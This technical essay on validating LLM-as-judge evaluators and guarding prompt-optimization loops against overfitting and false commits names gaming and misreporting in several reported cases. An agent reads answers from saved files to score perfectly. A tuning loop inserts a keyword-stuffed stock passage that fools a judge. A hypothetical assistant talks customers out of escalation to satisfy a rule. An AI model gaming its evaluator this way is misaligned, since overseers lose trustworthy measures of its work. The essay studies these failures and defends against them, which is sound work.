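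Another of Wahi's faulty labels revealed that the agent had found the answers in saved files. The label required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation, which no sensible reviewer would do, yet the agent scored 47 out of 47. Without access to the saved files, it scored 68.1%. Wahi now plants impossible cases in test suites so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

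A label can also be correct but impossible to predict from what the evaluator sees. In one AutoRefine experiment, the judge saw the agent's code change without the engineers' version. A second language model, called the teacher, also knew whether the change had passed its tests, and had to explain the result or abstain. It abstained on 12 of the 13 failures in the selection set, because the code looked correct, and on none of the 72 passes. Two teams of engineers, who weren't told the results, reviewed 25 failures that the teacher couldn't explain. One team missed 23 of them and the other missed 22. Tuning on labels like these is likely to cause overfitting, because an evaluator can match them only by picking up accidental features of the examples. It needs more information about each case to predict them from relevant evidence.

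The teacher removes such examples from the training set before tuning starts. To test whether it also removes wrong labels, Shahidi and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels on 185 changes. The teacher set aside 13 of 24 landed changes that they had relabelled as abandoned, but only 16 of 73 that were truly abandoned. It missed most of the opposite errors, keeping 19 of 22 abandoned changes relabelled as landed. Overall, the share of wrong labels fell from 24.9% to 20.4%. AutoRefine never filters its selection set this way. Dropping the cases that a model can't explain would raise the judge's score there without improving the judge.

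Teams often look for faulty labels by rechecking only the disagreements, which misses every error that the evaluator shares with the labels. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) used a sounder method to compare two judges that had disagreed on 252 of 3,000 responses. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus 252 responses on which the judges agreed, without seeing either verdict. The judges had agreed on 2,748 responses, so each agreement in the sample was weighted about 11 times as heavily as a disagreement. With this weighting, the better judge matched the human labels 91.4% of the time. An unweighted average would have given roughly 77%, because half the sample was hard cases. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* likewise reports agreement both on the cases a judge had flagged and on a random sample, on the grounds that either alone is misleading.

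### Standards that change during grading

Sometimes the labels have no settled standard to match. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests grading criteria and builds automatic checks from a user's grades. Most worked on a system that extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Their criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

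Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they noticed a new type of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, began by failing any output in which an extracted name was not a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they decided it was enough for most of the names to be proper nouns. One of these two also failed some outputs that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

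People need criteria before they can grade, but they discover many of their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve this, because people adapt their standards to the outputs they see, and a new model or prompt will produce different outputs. Their sessions lasted at most 75 minutes and most participants worked on a task that wasn't their own, so the standards of experts with an established policy may drift less. But the inconsistent verdicts that Carter, Honeycomb's expert, noticed suggest that experts' standards drift too.

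Revising the standard can improve it, but revising labels with the evaluator's verdicts in view is dangerous. Suppose an evaluator is right on 80 of 100 conversations, the expert's labels are right on 95, and their errors are unrelated. Both are wrong about one conversation, so they agree on 77 and disagree on 23. The label is wrong in four of the disagreements, and the evaluator is wrong in the other 19.

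The expert now reviews the 23 disagreements alongside the evaluator's explanations. The expert corrects the four bad labels, but also accepts four of the evaluator's wrong verdicts because the explanations are persuasive. Agreement rises from 77 to 85, although the evaluator's verdicts haven't changed. The labels still contain five errors, and the evaluator now makes all five. More tuning on these labels would reward the evaluator for keeping these errors.

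How easily verdicts sway graders probably depends on the task and the people. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels shifted towards a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task, but notes that specialists might be harder to sway. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labelled emotions in 40 texts and agreed with a model 70 to 80% of the time when they could see its labels. Without those labels, they agreed with it only slightly less and took about 50% longer. The small difference in agreement is reassuring, but a study of 40 texts could have missed a moderate bias.

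Kochelka and colleagues used a safer procedure. They hid the judge's scores before they began, discussed every unclear sentence, added each decision to the written guidelines, and reviewed every label at the end. Reviewing every label stops the changes from favouring the evaluator. After such a review, a keep-or-revert loop must also rescore the incumbent prompt, because its saved score is based on the old labels.

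### Correcting a pass rate for the evaluator's errors

Once a team knows an evaluator's error rates, it can correct for them. Let θ be the true pass rate of the system under evaluation, q₁ the share of good outputs that the evaluator passes, and q₀ the share of bad outputs that it fails. The first section's formula for a reported failure rate works for passes too. On average, the evaluator reports a pass rate of

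p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They tested it on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They estimated the judge's error rates from 10% of the votes and used those rates to correct its results on the rest, which reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six chatbots.

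The formula is only as good as the error rates, and rates from the development set are usually too favourable. Suppose that the tuned customer-support evaluator passes 95% of the good conversations and fails 90% of the bad ones in its development set, but that its true rates are 88% and 75%. The team uses it to compare two assistants whose true pass rates are 70% and 80%:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Difference |
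|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 points |
| Evaluator's raw pass rate | 69.1% | 75.4% | 6.3 points |
| Corrected with development rates | 69.5% | 76.9% | 7.4 points |
| Corrected with true rates | 70.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 points |

For assistant A, the raw rate is 0.88 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.691, and the correction with development rates gives (0.691 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.695. The evaluator's real errors multiply every real difference in pass rates by 0.88 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.63. Dividing by 0.63 would undo this, but the team divides by 0.85, so the real 10-point difference appears as 7.4 points. The estimate for assistant A is nearly right only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel at that pass rate.

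Fresh labels remove this bias but leave a good deal of uncertainty. If the evaluator grades n outputs, and the team estimates its error rates from m₁ good and m₀ bad labelled examples, the variance of the corrected pass rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Grading more outputs shrinks only the first term. With 50 fresh labels of each kind and the true error rates above, assistant B's corrected pass rate has a standard error of about 6 points, however many conversations the evaluator grades. An expert who labelled 100 of B's conversations directly would get a standard error of 4 points. But if the team put the overfitted error rates from its development labels into the formula, it would calculate about 3 points and wrongly prefer the evaluator as the more precise method.

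The evaluator is more useful for comparing systems. If its error rates are the same for both assistants, uncertainty in those 100 labels adds a standard error of only about 1.2 points to the 10-point difference, and the team can reuse the labels for further comparisons.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the new system's true pass rate differs from that of the labelled examples, whereas several alternative methods become biased. The correction fails if the evaluator's error rates change, for example because one assistant writes longer or more polished replies. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for each type of output, which requires more labels.

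In the faithfulness study, for example, Kimi scored sentences about true facts 0.35 points higher than human graders did, and sentences about altered facts 0.16 points higher. This 0.19-point difference is almost four times the 0.049-point effect measured with Kimi. Kochelka and colleagues therefore accept that they can't cleanly separate the effect from Kimi's bias, even though its overall agreement held up on fresh labels.

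### When another loop optimizes against the evaluator

An evaluator's error rates are especially likely to change when a second loop uses its verdicts as a score. Suppose the company now has an agent improve the support assistant's prompt, and keeps each change that raises the evaluator's pass rate. That rate goes up if the assistant handles more conversations correctly, but also if the evaluator passes more of the conversations that the assistant handles badly, and the loop keeps the change in either case.

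Suppose the assistant's true pass rate stays at 70%, but the loop arrives at a way of phrasing replies that makes the evaluator pass 60% of bad conversations instead of 25%. The reported pass rate rises from 69.1% to 79.6%. Correcting it with the error rates from before the loop ran makes the estimate worse, at 86.7%, because the formula counts the whole increase as better conversations.

An overfitted evaluator has more loopholes of this kind. The rule that a withdrawn request needs no handover was harmless when customers changed their minds on their own. But an assistant that learned to talk customers out of seeing a manager would satisfy the rule every time.

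Wahi saw a loop exploit a judge that gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The judge compared an agent's explanations of problems in contracts with those of human reviewers. The loop added an instruction to begin each explanation with a stock passage full of these keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems. More test contracts would not have exposed this, since the stock passage works on any contract.

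One partial check is to score the result with a different judge. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, did this with questions from Swiss law exams. They tuned prompts for four models that answered the questions, using either Qwen3-32B, a lenient judge, or DeepSeek-V3, a stricter one. Each search used 60 questions for feedback and 240 for selection, and the test had 2,541. They then scored each prompt on the test questions with both judges. The gains are in points on a 100-point scale:

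| Model answering | Tuned on Qwen: gain by Qwen | Tuned on Qwen: gain by DeepSeek | Tuned on DeepSeek: gain by DeepSeek | Tuned on DeepSeek: gain by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.7 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

Every prompt improved under both judges, so none of the searches produced gains that came only from one judge's quirks. But the prompts tuned on DeepSeek always gained less when Qwen scored them. Even with DeepSeek as the judge, three of the four prompts tuned on Qwen beat those tuned on DeepSeek.

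Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' feedback. Qwen's comments led to general advice on structuring an answer, while DeepSeek's led to prohibitions and to rules about particular cases, including one on which articles of the Swiss criminal code to ignore in a defamation question. They recommend tuning with a lenient judge. But they used only one judge of each type, so the cause could be some other difference between the two models.

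Two judges may also both give higher scores to a certain style, so a prompt could score well with both without producing better legal answers. To rule that out, legal experts would have to grade a sample of answers from before and after tuning, without knowing which were which or how the judges had scored them.

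## Requiring stronger evidence before a change is kept

The basic loop puts no limit on false commits. Each verdict that an edit changes is a discordant pair, which counts as a win if the candidate is right and a loss if the incumbent is. If a worthless edit changes ten of the customer-support evaluator's verdicts, the loop keeps it 38% of the time, because it needs only six wins. Stricter rules lower that figure, but they also reject more of the edits that help.

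### Requiring a minimum gain

The simplest stricter rule is a fixed margin, but a worthless change is more likely to pass it if it changes many verdicts. Suppose the team keeps a candidate only if it gets at least six more verdicts right than the incumbent. An edit that changes six verdicts must get all six right, which a worthless edit does 1.6% of the time. An edit that changes ten must get at least eight right, which a worthless edit does 5.5% of the time. But a complete rewrite that changes 30 verdicts needs only 18 right and 12 wrong, and a worthless rewrite does at least that well 18% of the time.

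The margin can instead grow with the number of discordant pairs. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), a method for improving an agent's written instructions, requires a candidate to lead by at least one standard error on a fresh batch of examples. A candidate that is only as good as the current instructions passes about one time in six. The paper describes the requirement as a screening threshold and doesn't correct it for the number of candidates or rounds.

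Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, set a margin by simulating the loop with candidates identical to the original instructions, so that any apparent gain comes from randomness in the agent's runs. They recommend keeping an edit only if its gain is larger than that. They tested three optimizers on long tasks such as customer service, with at most 30 development tasks. Identical candidates would have shown gains as large as those the optimizers reported, and on test tasks the success rate of the 16 tuned sets of instructions was only 0.1 points higher than the original's. The method suits agents whose results vary from run to run. For an evaluator that gives nearly the same verdicts every time, the margin would be near zero, but an edit could still score higher by chance because of which conversations are in the set.

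A team that cares most about not breaking what works can set separate limits for fixes and breakages. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule under which the gain on tasks the agent was failing must exceed the largest loss the rule tolerates on the others, plus an allowance for sampling error. This becomes impossible when accuracy is already near 100%. An evaluator that is 97% accurate can gain at most 3 points. If the rule tolerates a 5% change on the conversations it gets right, the possible loss is 4.85 points, so no candidate can pass, even one that breaks nothing. The paper therefore offers a second version that uses each candidate's measured losses instead.

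### Testing wins against losses

A paired sign test, also called McNemar's exact test, sets the risk directly. It treats the discordant pairs as fair coin flips, and its p-value is the probability of getting at least the observed number of wins. For 12 wins and 4 losses it is

(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1)/65,536 = 0.038

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to win 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 of the 16 flips. A team that requires a p-value of 0.05 or less would keep this candidate. However many verdicts an edit changes, a worthless one passes at most 5% of the time.

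This holds for one candidate, tested once on fresh labels, with the number of labels fixed in advance. If someone instead recomputes the p-value after every discordant pair and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05, they will keep a worthless candidate almost 9% of the time within 16 pairs. With unlimited examples, they would eventually keep every worthless candidate. Sengupta (2026) argues in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that an agent that checks its own results every round therefore needs a test that stays valid under repeated checking.

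*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that choosing the best of several candidates before testing it also breaks the guarantee. If four worthless candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 19% of the time. One remedy is to choose the winner on half of the labels and test it on the other half, but this leaves the customer-support team only 50 labels for each step.

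### Correcting for the number of rounds

Fifty tests, each with a 5% risk of a false commit, can produce 2.5 false commits on average. A Bonferroni correction divides a total permitted risk of 5% among the tests, so each gets 0.05/50 = 0.001. The chance of at least one false commit is never more than the sum of the tests' separate risks, so it is at most 5%. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid by itself, and the correction can't fix a test that is invalid because it reuses labels.

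The stricter requirement makes it much harder to keep a change. A candidate with 16 discordant pairs now needs 15 wins, so a result of 12 wins to 4 losses no longer passes.

The team must also know the number of rounds in advance. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving the k-th test a threshold of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These thresholds never add up to more than 0.05, however long the loop runs, but they shrink fast, and the tenth is 0.00045. Wu and colleagues considered a candidate that truly wins 55% of discordant pairs, with at most 512 pairs to test it on. They calculated that their test would keep it 28.7% of the time at a threshold of 0.05 but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth threshold. Their particular test is partly responsible for the low rate, but no test could keep this candidate more than 14.6% of the time at the tenth threshold.

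### PACE's bets

PACE, the method ZayxShawn proposed in June 2026, allows checking after every example. It treats each comparison as a series of bets that the candidate is better:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same development example. If both are right or both are wrong, move to the next example.
3. Bet half the current wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
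4. Keep the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the examples run out first, restore the incumbent.

A worthless change rarely reaches 20 coins. Suppose 1,000 worthless candidates each start with one coin. Every bet is fair or worse, so on average their total never exceeds 1,000 coins, whatever rule decides when each one stops. Each candidate that reaches 20 stops there with at least 20 coins, and none can have less than zero. So on average at most 50 of the 1,000, or 5%, can reach 20, because more than 50 would together hold over 1,000 coins. The threshold of 20 is 1/0.05, and a team that wanted a 1% limit would use 100.

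With 12 wins and 4 losses, the wealth ends at

1.5¹² × 0.5⁴ = 8.1

The paired test accepts this candidate, with a p-value of 0.038 regardless of the order of the results. PACE would usually reject it, but its decision can depend on the order. If the first eight results are all wins, the wealth reaches 25.6 and PACE keeps the candidate without running the rest. If the four losses come first, the wealth falls to 0.06 and the 12 wins raise it only to 8.1. The wealth reaches 20 at some point in about one in six of the possible orders.

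The rules are easiest to compare on an edit that changes exactly ten verdicts. In the last column below, the edit truly improves accuracy by 5 points. It fixes 7.5% of conversations and breaks 2.5%, so three quarters of its discordant pairs are fixes.

| Rule | Wins needed out of 10 | Worthless edit kept | Real 5-point improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increase | 6 | 37.7% | 92.2% |
| Margin of six verdicts | 8 | 5.5% | 52.6% |
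| Paired test at 5% | 9 | 1.1% | 24.4% |
| PACE | the first 8 | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Paired test, Bonferroni for 50 rounds | 10 | 0.1% | 5.6% |

With 100 labels, every rule strict enough to stop most worthless edits also rejects a large share of the good ones. More labels make this tradeoff less severe. With 400 labels and 40 discordant pairs, the paired test would keep about 95% of the 5-point improvements, and the Bonferroni version would keep 44%.

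PACE's fixed bet also makes it miss two more kinds of good edit. The first is any edit that changes fewer than eight verdicts. Seven wins and no losses bring the wealth to only 17.1, though the p-value is 0.008. The second is an edit that wins too few of the discordant pairs. A loss shrinks the wealth by more than a win grows it, so the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of them. An edit that fixes 6% of conversations and breaks 4% is a real 2-point improvement, but it wins only 60%, so PACE will usually reject it even with thousands of labels. Smaller bets would detect it, but more slowly. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues split the starting wealth among four bet sizes, from 10% to 75%, which keeps the 5% limit and works better when the size of the gain is unknown.

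### What PACE's experiments found

ZayxShawn tested PACE with the Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and the school arithmetic problems mentioned earlier. A separate language model proposed one prompt edit per round, and the loop scored each edit on its 40 development problems. ZayxShawn then checked every kept change on 120 audit problems that the loop never used. A change counted as false if it didn't raise accuracy there.

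In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so one large improvement was available. These are averages over five runs with different random seeds:

| Model size | Rule | Changes kept per run | False | Gain in audit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Any increase | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion | Any increase | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
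| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

PACE kept the one real improvement every time and nothing else. On the smaller model, this made no difference to final accuracy. On the larger model, the any-increase rule did badly in some runs (its gains had a standard deviation of 30 points, against 4 for PACE). ZayxShawn regards the 20-point difference as within the noise of five seeds. The false-commit rates are also rough, because they come from only 15 to 17 kept changes per model, and 120 audit problems are too few to classify small effects reliably.

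The second experiment, in which no large improvement was available, showed churn. Over three seeds, the any-increase rule kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and the audit classed 72 to 100% of them as false. PACE kept fewer than one change per run. Most of the false changes did little harm. Under the any-increase rule, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, with a standard deviation of 3.0. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points, but with a standard deviation of 7.0, and the largest lost nothing.

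An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of examples did about as well as PACE in both experiments. The main benefit of PACE's early stopping was that it reduced the number of evaluations. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, PACE needed 1,712 paired evaluations, compared with 2,080 for the any-increase rule.

ZayxShawn also tried a milder harmful instruction, whose removal raised the score by about 18 points. PACE gained 14 of those points with no false commits, while the any-increase rule gained all 18, but 17% of its commits were false. Eighteen points is still a large effect for a prompt edit, so PACE would probably miss more in ordinary tuning than the 4 points it missed here.

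### Where the 5% limit stops applying

PACE's guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so false commits can add up over many rounds, as they do with an uncorrected paired test. ZayxShawn tried a correction across rounds, but it was so strict that at one setting it missed the large planted improvement entirely.

The guarantee also assumes that the labels used to test a candidate didn't help shape it. Suppose the customer-support agent proposes an edit with several new rules, and the edit gets 12 wins and 4 losses in an unlucky order, so PACE rejects it. The agent reads the log, keeps the rules behind the wins and drops the others. The new candidate gets the same 12 wins without the losses, and its wealth passes 20 at the eighth win. But the bets were no longer fair, because the agent had already seen the results it was betting on. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover such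 feedback and relies on the experiments instead. Other methods, including REUSE, restrict what the proposer can learn from the scores.

### Racing several candidates

*HERO* (Lu, Ossowski et al., 2026) combines paired comparisons with a small margin. It tunes the prompts that a language model uses to write database queries and Python programs. In each of five rounds, HERO generates four candidate prompts and runs them on the same 50 examples as the current prompt. It can then run two more batches of 50 examples. It uses one to test the candidate with the largest average gain. It uses the other to test the strongest rival if that rival's gain plus one standard error exceeds the margin of 1 percentage point. Otherwise, it can use that batch to test the leader again. HERO keeps the best candidate if its final average gain is above 1 percentage point.

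This saves evaluations by dropping hopeless candidates after 50 examples, but it isn't a strong defence against luck. The standard error affects only which candidates get more examples, not the final decision. On 50 examples, one extra correct answer is worth 2 points and clears the margin, so the rule is no stricter than accepting any increase. On 100 examples, it takes two extra correct answers. These counts are approximate because HERO averages its results by database or subject area. If four worthless candidates each changed 10% of the answers independently, the best of them would clear the margin on 100 examples about three times in four.

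HERO nevertheless improved accuracy on unseen test problems by 4 to 12 points on four benchmarks with GPT-5, more than GEPA and three other optimizers did. The acceptance rule may have contributed little to these gains. Lu and colleagues varied the feedback, the number of candidates and the number of rounds, but not the rule. HERO also saves every candidate that clears the margin and chooses among them at the end. On one benchmark, it made that choice using up to 1,400 questions from databases the loop had not used, which protects much better than a 1-point margin. On the other three benchmarks, it reused the examples from the loop.

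BranchCert provides a formal guarantee for a whole batch of candidates. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, tested it on a loop in which Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own instructions, with eight candidates per round. A candidate qualified if it gained at least 2 points on 1,500 maths problems and lost no more than 2 on 1,500 general-knowledge questions. BranchCert runs the candidates on these tasks in random order, places bets much as PACE does, and stops when it has found a qualifying candidate or ruled them all out. It divides a 5% error budget among all the rounds. In 384 replays of recorded rounds, it made no wrong decisions and used 19.4% of the possible evaluations.

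They also ran live loops with equal budgets and three seeds. A rule based on GEPA's filter, which accepts a candidate that beats the incumbent on three maths problems without doing worse on a small control batch, kept 22 changes. Eighteen of them didn't qualify, though some may have been real gains of under 2 points. Maths test accuracy fell by 0.8 points. BranchCert kept three changes, all qualifying, and gained 11.2 points. A loop that also rescored candidates that passed the filter on the full development set, as GEPA does, gained 7.5 points, which is not clearly different from BranchCert's gain.

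BranchCert's guarantee covers only the fixed set of tasks, not new ones. With 3,000 tasks the distinction is small, and the final prompts of the recorded runs gained an average of 4.9 points on 500 new maths problems, with a standard error of 1.9. With 100 labels the guarantee would be useless. The customer-support team can run every candidate on all 100 conversations, so it already knows which version scores highest on them, but it doesn't know how the versions would score on other conversations.

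### False commits and missed gains

How strict the rule should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Wu and colleagues compared a 5% test for each change with a 5% budget for the whole run, in four simulated settings with 2,000 runs each. The budget reduced the share of runs with any false commit from 3–4% to about 0.2%, but it also lowered final performance and used more evaluations in all four settings. Almost all the false commits it prevented were changes with no effect on accuracy. Strict tests can also be too slow to use. Sengupta designed one for edits to an agent's instructions and tools, then left it out of the live experiments because it took too long.

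If the team simply wants the largest average improvement, it can choose the margin from the proposer's record. Hu and Tang give the rule for a single comparison on fresh labels, where proposals have an average true effect of μ with standard deviation s, and the measurement has standard error e. The best policy is to keep a candidate if its measured gain exceeds

−μe²/s²

Suppose the customer-support agent's edits lower accuracy by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the paired standard error on 100 labels is 3.2 points. The margin should be 2 × 10/4, or 5 points. With 400 labels it falls to 1.25 points. If the average edit had no effect on accuracy, the margin would be zero, and keeping any increase would be the best rule. In practice, the average effect is rarely zero. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but only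 4 to 39% of later rewrites did.

These calculations don't guarantee a better prompt at the end of a long run. Hu and Tang tested this in a preregistered study in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Over whole runs, a margin of this kind didn't beat the any-increase rule, and neither did choosing changes on half of the labels and confirming them on the other half. ZayxShawn had reported a drop in accuracy when no real improvement was available. Hu and Tang saw that drop in their exploratory runs but not in the preregistered ones.

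One possible reason is that a current prompt that scored well by luck is harder to beat when the same labels are reused, so the any-increase rule becomes stricter as the run goes on. Hu and Tang found signs of this but could not isolate it as the cause. Even under the any-increase rule, the final prompt still scored 13 to 20 points higher on 16 development examples than on 600 held-out ones. With 256 development examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

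## Limiting what the loop learns from the labels

The 5% limit of a paired test holds only if the labels used to test a candidate didn't influence it. A loop that reuses its labels always breaks this condition, because the proposer sees at least which changes were kept. But the team controls how much else the proposer sees. The less the customer-support agent learns about the 100 development labels, the fewer ways its final prompt can depend on them. This limits how far the development score can differ from population performance, whatever the agent writes.

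### Counting feedback histories

If the agent learns only whether the loop kept each change, then after 50 rounds it has received a sequence of 50 yes-or-no answers. If everything else that affects the agent is fixed, including its model, its training examples and the random numbers used to choose its words, each possible sequence leads to one final prompt. In principle, someone could list all these prompts without seeing any development labels, by running the agent once with each possible sequence of answers. The real run must end at one of the prompts on that list.

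A bound follows in three steps. Let N be the number of possible histories and n the number of labels.

1. For one prompt chosen before anyone looks at the labels, the chance that its score differs from its population performance by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality.
2. The chance that this happens to at least one of the N prompts is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2N × e^(−2nε²).
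3. Set that sum equal to δ, the risk the team accepts, and solve for the margin:

ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt on the list scores within ε of its population performance, so the final prompt does too. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proved a more general version in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If any fixed analysis has at most a probability β of misleading the analyst, and the data can influence the choice of analysis only through an output with N possible values, then the chosen analysis has at most a probability Nβ of misleading the analyst. Each extra bit of feedback doubles N and therefore doubles this bound.

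Here are the margins for 50 rounds at 95% confidence:

| What the agent learns in each round | Possible histories | Margin with 100 labels | Labels for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 14 points | 740 |
| Kept or not, stopping after three kept changes | at most 20,876 | 26 points | 2,700 |
| Kept or not | 2⁵⁰ | 44 points | 7,700 |
| The score, as a whole percentage | 101⁵⁰ | over 100 points | 47,000 |
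| Whether each verdict was right | 2⁵⁰ⁿ | over 100 points | no number is enough |

In the last row, more labels don't help, because each new label also adds to what the agent learns.

These margins are limits for the worst possible proposer, so the actual error can be much smaller. With 50 unrelated prompts of equal quality, for example, the winner's score is about 9 points too high, compared with the 44-point margin in the table. A margin above 100 points means only that this argument guarantees nothing. This bound includes a penalty only for feedback, not for prompt length, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound added a large penalty for a 300-word prompt.

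The argument requires that the agent have no other access to the labels. The count of histories is too low if the agent reads the conversations its evaluator got wrong, or if a person who has seen the scores rewrites the agent's instructions. A language model may also have memorised a public benchmark during training, though this is less likely with a company's own support conversations.

### The reusable holdout

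Dwork and colleagues used a different idea to let an analyst check results against a held-out set many times. Their method, Thresholdout, gives the analyst full access to a training set but puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. (This holdout is a development set, since its answers shape later work.) For each prompt or other model that the analyst submits, the program does the following:

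1. Compute the average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little random noise, return the training score.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout score with random noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

Suppose a prompt scores 91% on the training examples and 89% on the holdout. The analyst gets back the 91% they already knew, so they learn only that the two scores are close. If the prompt has overfitted the training examples and instead scores 80% on the holdout, the analyst gets a figure near 80%.

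The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's record. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *The reusable holdout* that changing any one example hardly affects the probability of any answer. An analyst can therefore learn how a prompt does on the holdout as a whole, but too little about particular examples to tailor a prompt to them. The protection weakens gradually as the analyst asks more questions, and the budget limits how much it can weaken.

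The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen error of the true average until the budget runs out. The total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number that reveal overfitting can grow only at nearly the rate of its square. Checks that catch overfitting therefore use up the budget much faster than checks on results that hold up.

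Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. The analyst picked attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the best 500. When the analyst used the holdout in the ordinary way, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on it. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, and the accuracy it reported was within about 4 points of the true value. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

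This method is a poor fit for the customer-support team. With 100 training and 100 holdout conversations, the difference between two 80% scores has a standard error of 5.7 points, so it would exceed a 4-point threshold by chance about half the time, soon using up the budget. The theorem's conditions for the formal guarantee require about 5 million labels for 50 prompts, a 5-point error and 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and their own experiment used less noise than the proof requires.

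Another method, SparseValidate, adds no noise. The analyst may ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout, and the program stops after B yes answers. Over m questions, this allows at most about m^B different sequences of answers, far fewer than the 2^m possible without the limit when B is small. A question can use any measure, so an evaluator's team could ask whether kappa is above 0.6.

### The Ladder

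Blum and Hardt applied the same counting argument to competition leaderboards, where entrants submit repeatedly and see a score each time. Their Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only if the submission beats the published best by more than a step size η, and it rounds that score to a multiple of η. Otherwise, it repeats the old score.

If the step is 5 points and the published best is 80%, a submission that scores 84% leaves the display at 80%, and the entrant can't distinguish it from one that scores 60%. A submission that scores 87% changes the display to 85%, and the next one must then score above 90% to change it again. Because each rise is at least 5 points, the published score can rise at most 20 times, however many submissions there are. A list of when the score rose and to what describes the whole history, so the number of possible histories grows far more slowly than it would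 if every submission got a score.

The Ladder guarantees less than Thresholdout does. It promises only that the published best is close to the true performance of the best submission so far, and it may say nothing about the others. The error is at most of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

for k submissions and n labels. The cube root comes from a trade-off in the step size, since a small step permits more updates and a large one makes the score coarser. Blum and Hardt also tried the majority-vote attack on the Ladder, adapting it to combine only the submissions that had set a record. The published score was then no more inflated than the best of k random guesses would be.

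They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest. The Ladder's top ten was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already reliable, but not that it prevents overfitting in practice.

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, worked out how many labels the Ladder needs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a precision of 10 points takes about 1,000 labels and a precision of 1 point takes about a million. With the constants, Zheng's formula gives about 15,000 labels for a precision of 10 points with 50 submissions and 95% confidence.

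Zheng also found two weaknesses that matter for prompt loops. One is in a version of the Ladder that Blum and Hardt offer for practical use, where the step size is one paired standard error. An attacker can exploit this by changing two answers at a time. If both changes are right, the score on 100 labels rises by 2 points and the paired standard error is only 1.4 points, so the Ladder publishes the gain. An agent that adds narrow exceptions to an evaluator's prompt could do the same unintentionally, since an exception that fixes two conversations and breaks none would pass. A fixed step of 5 points would prevent this.

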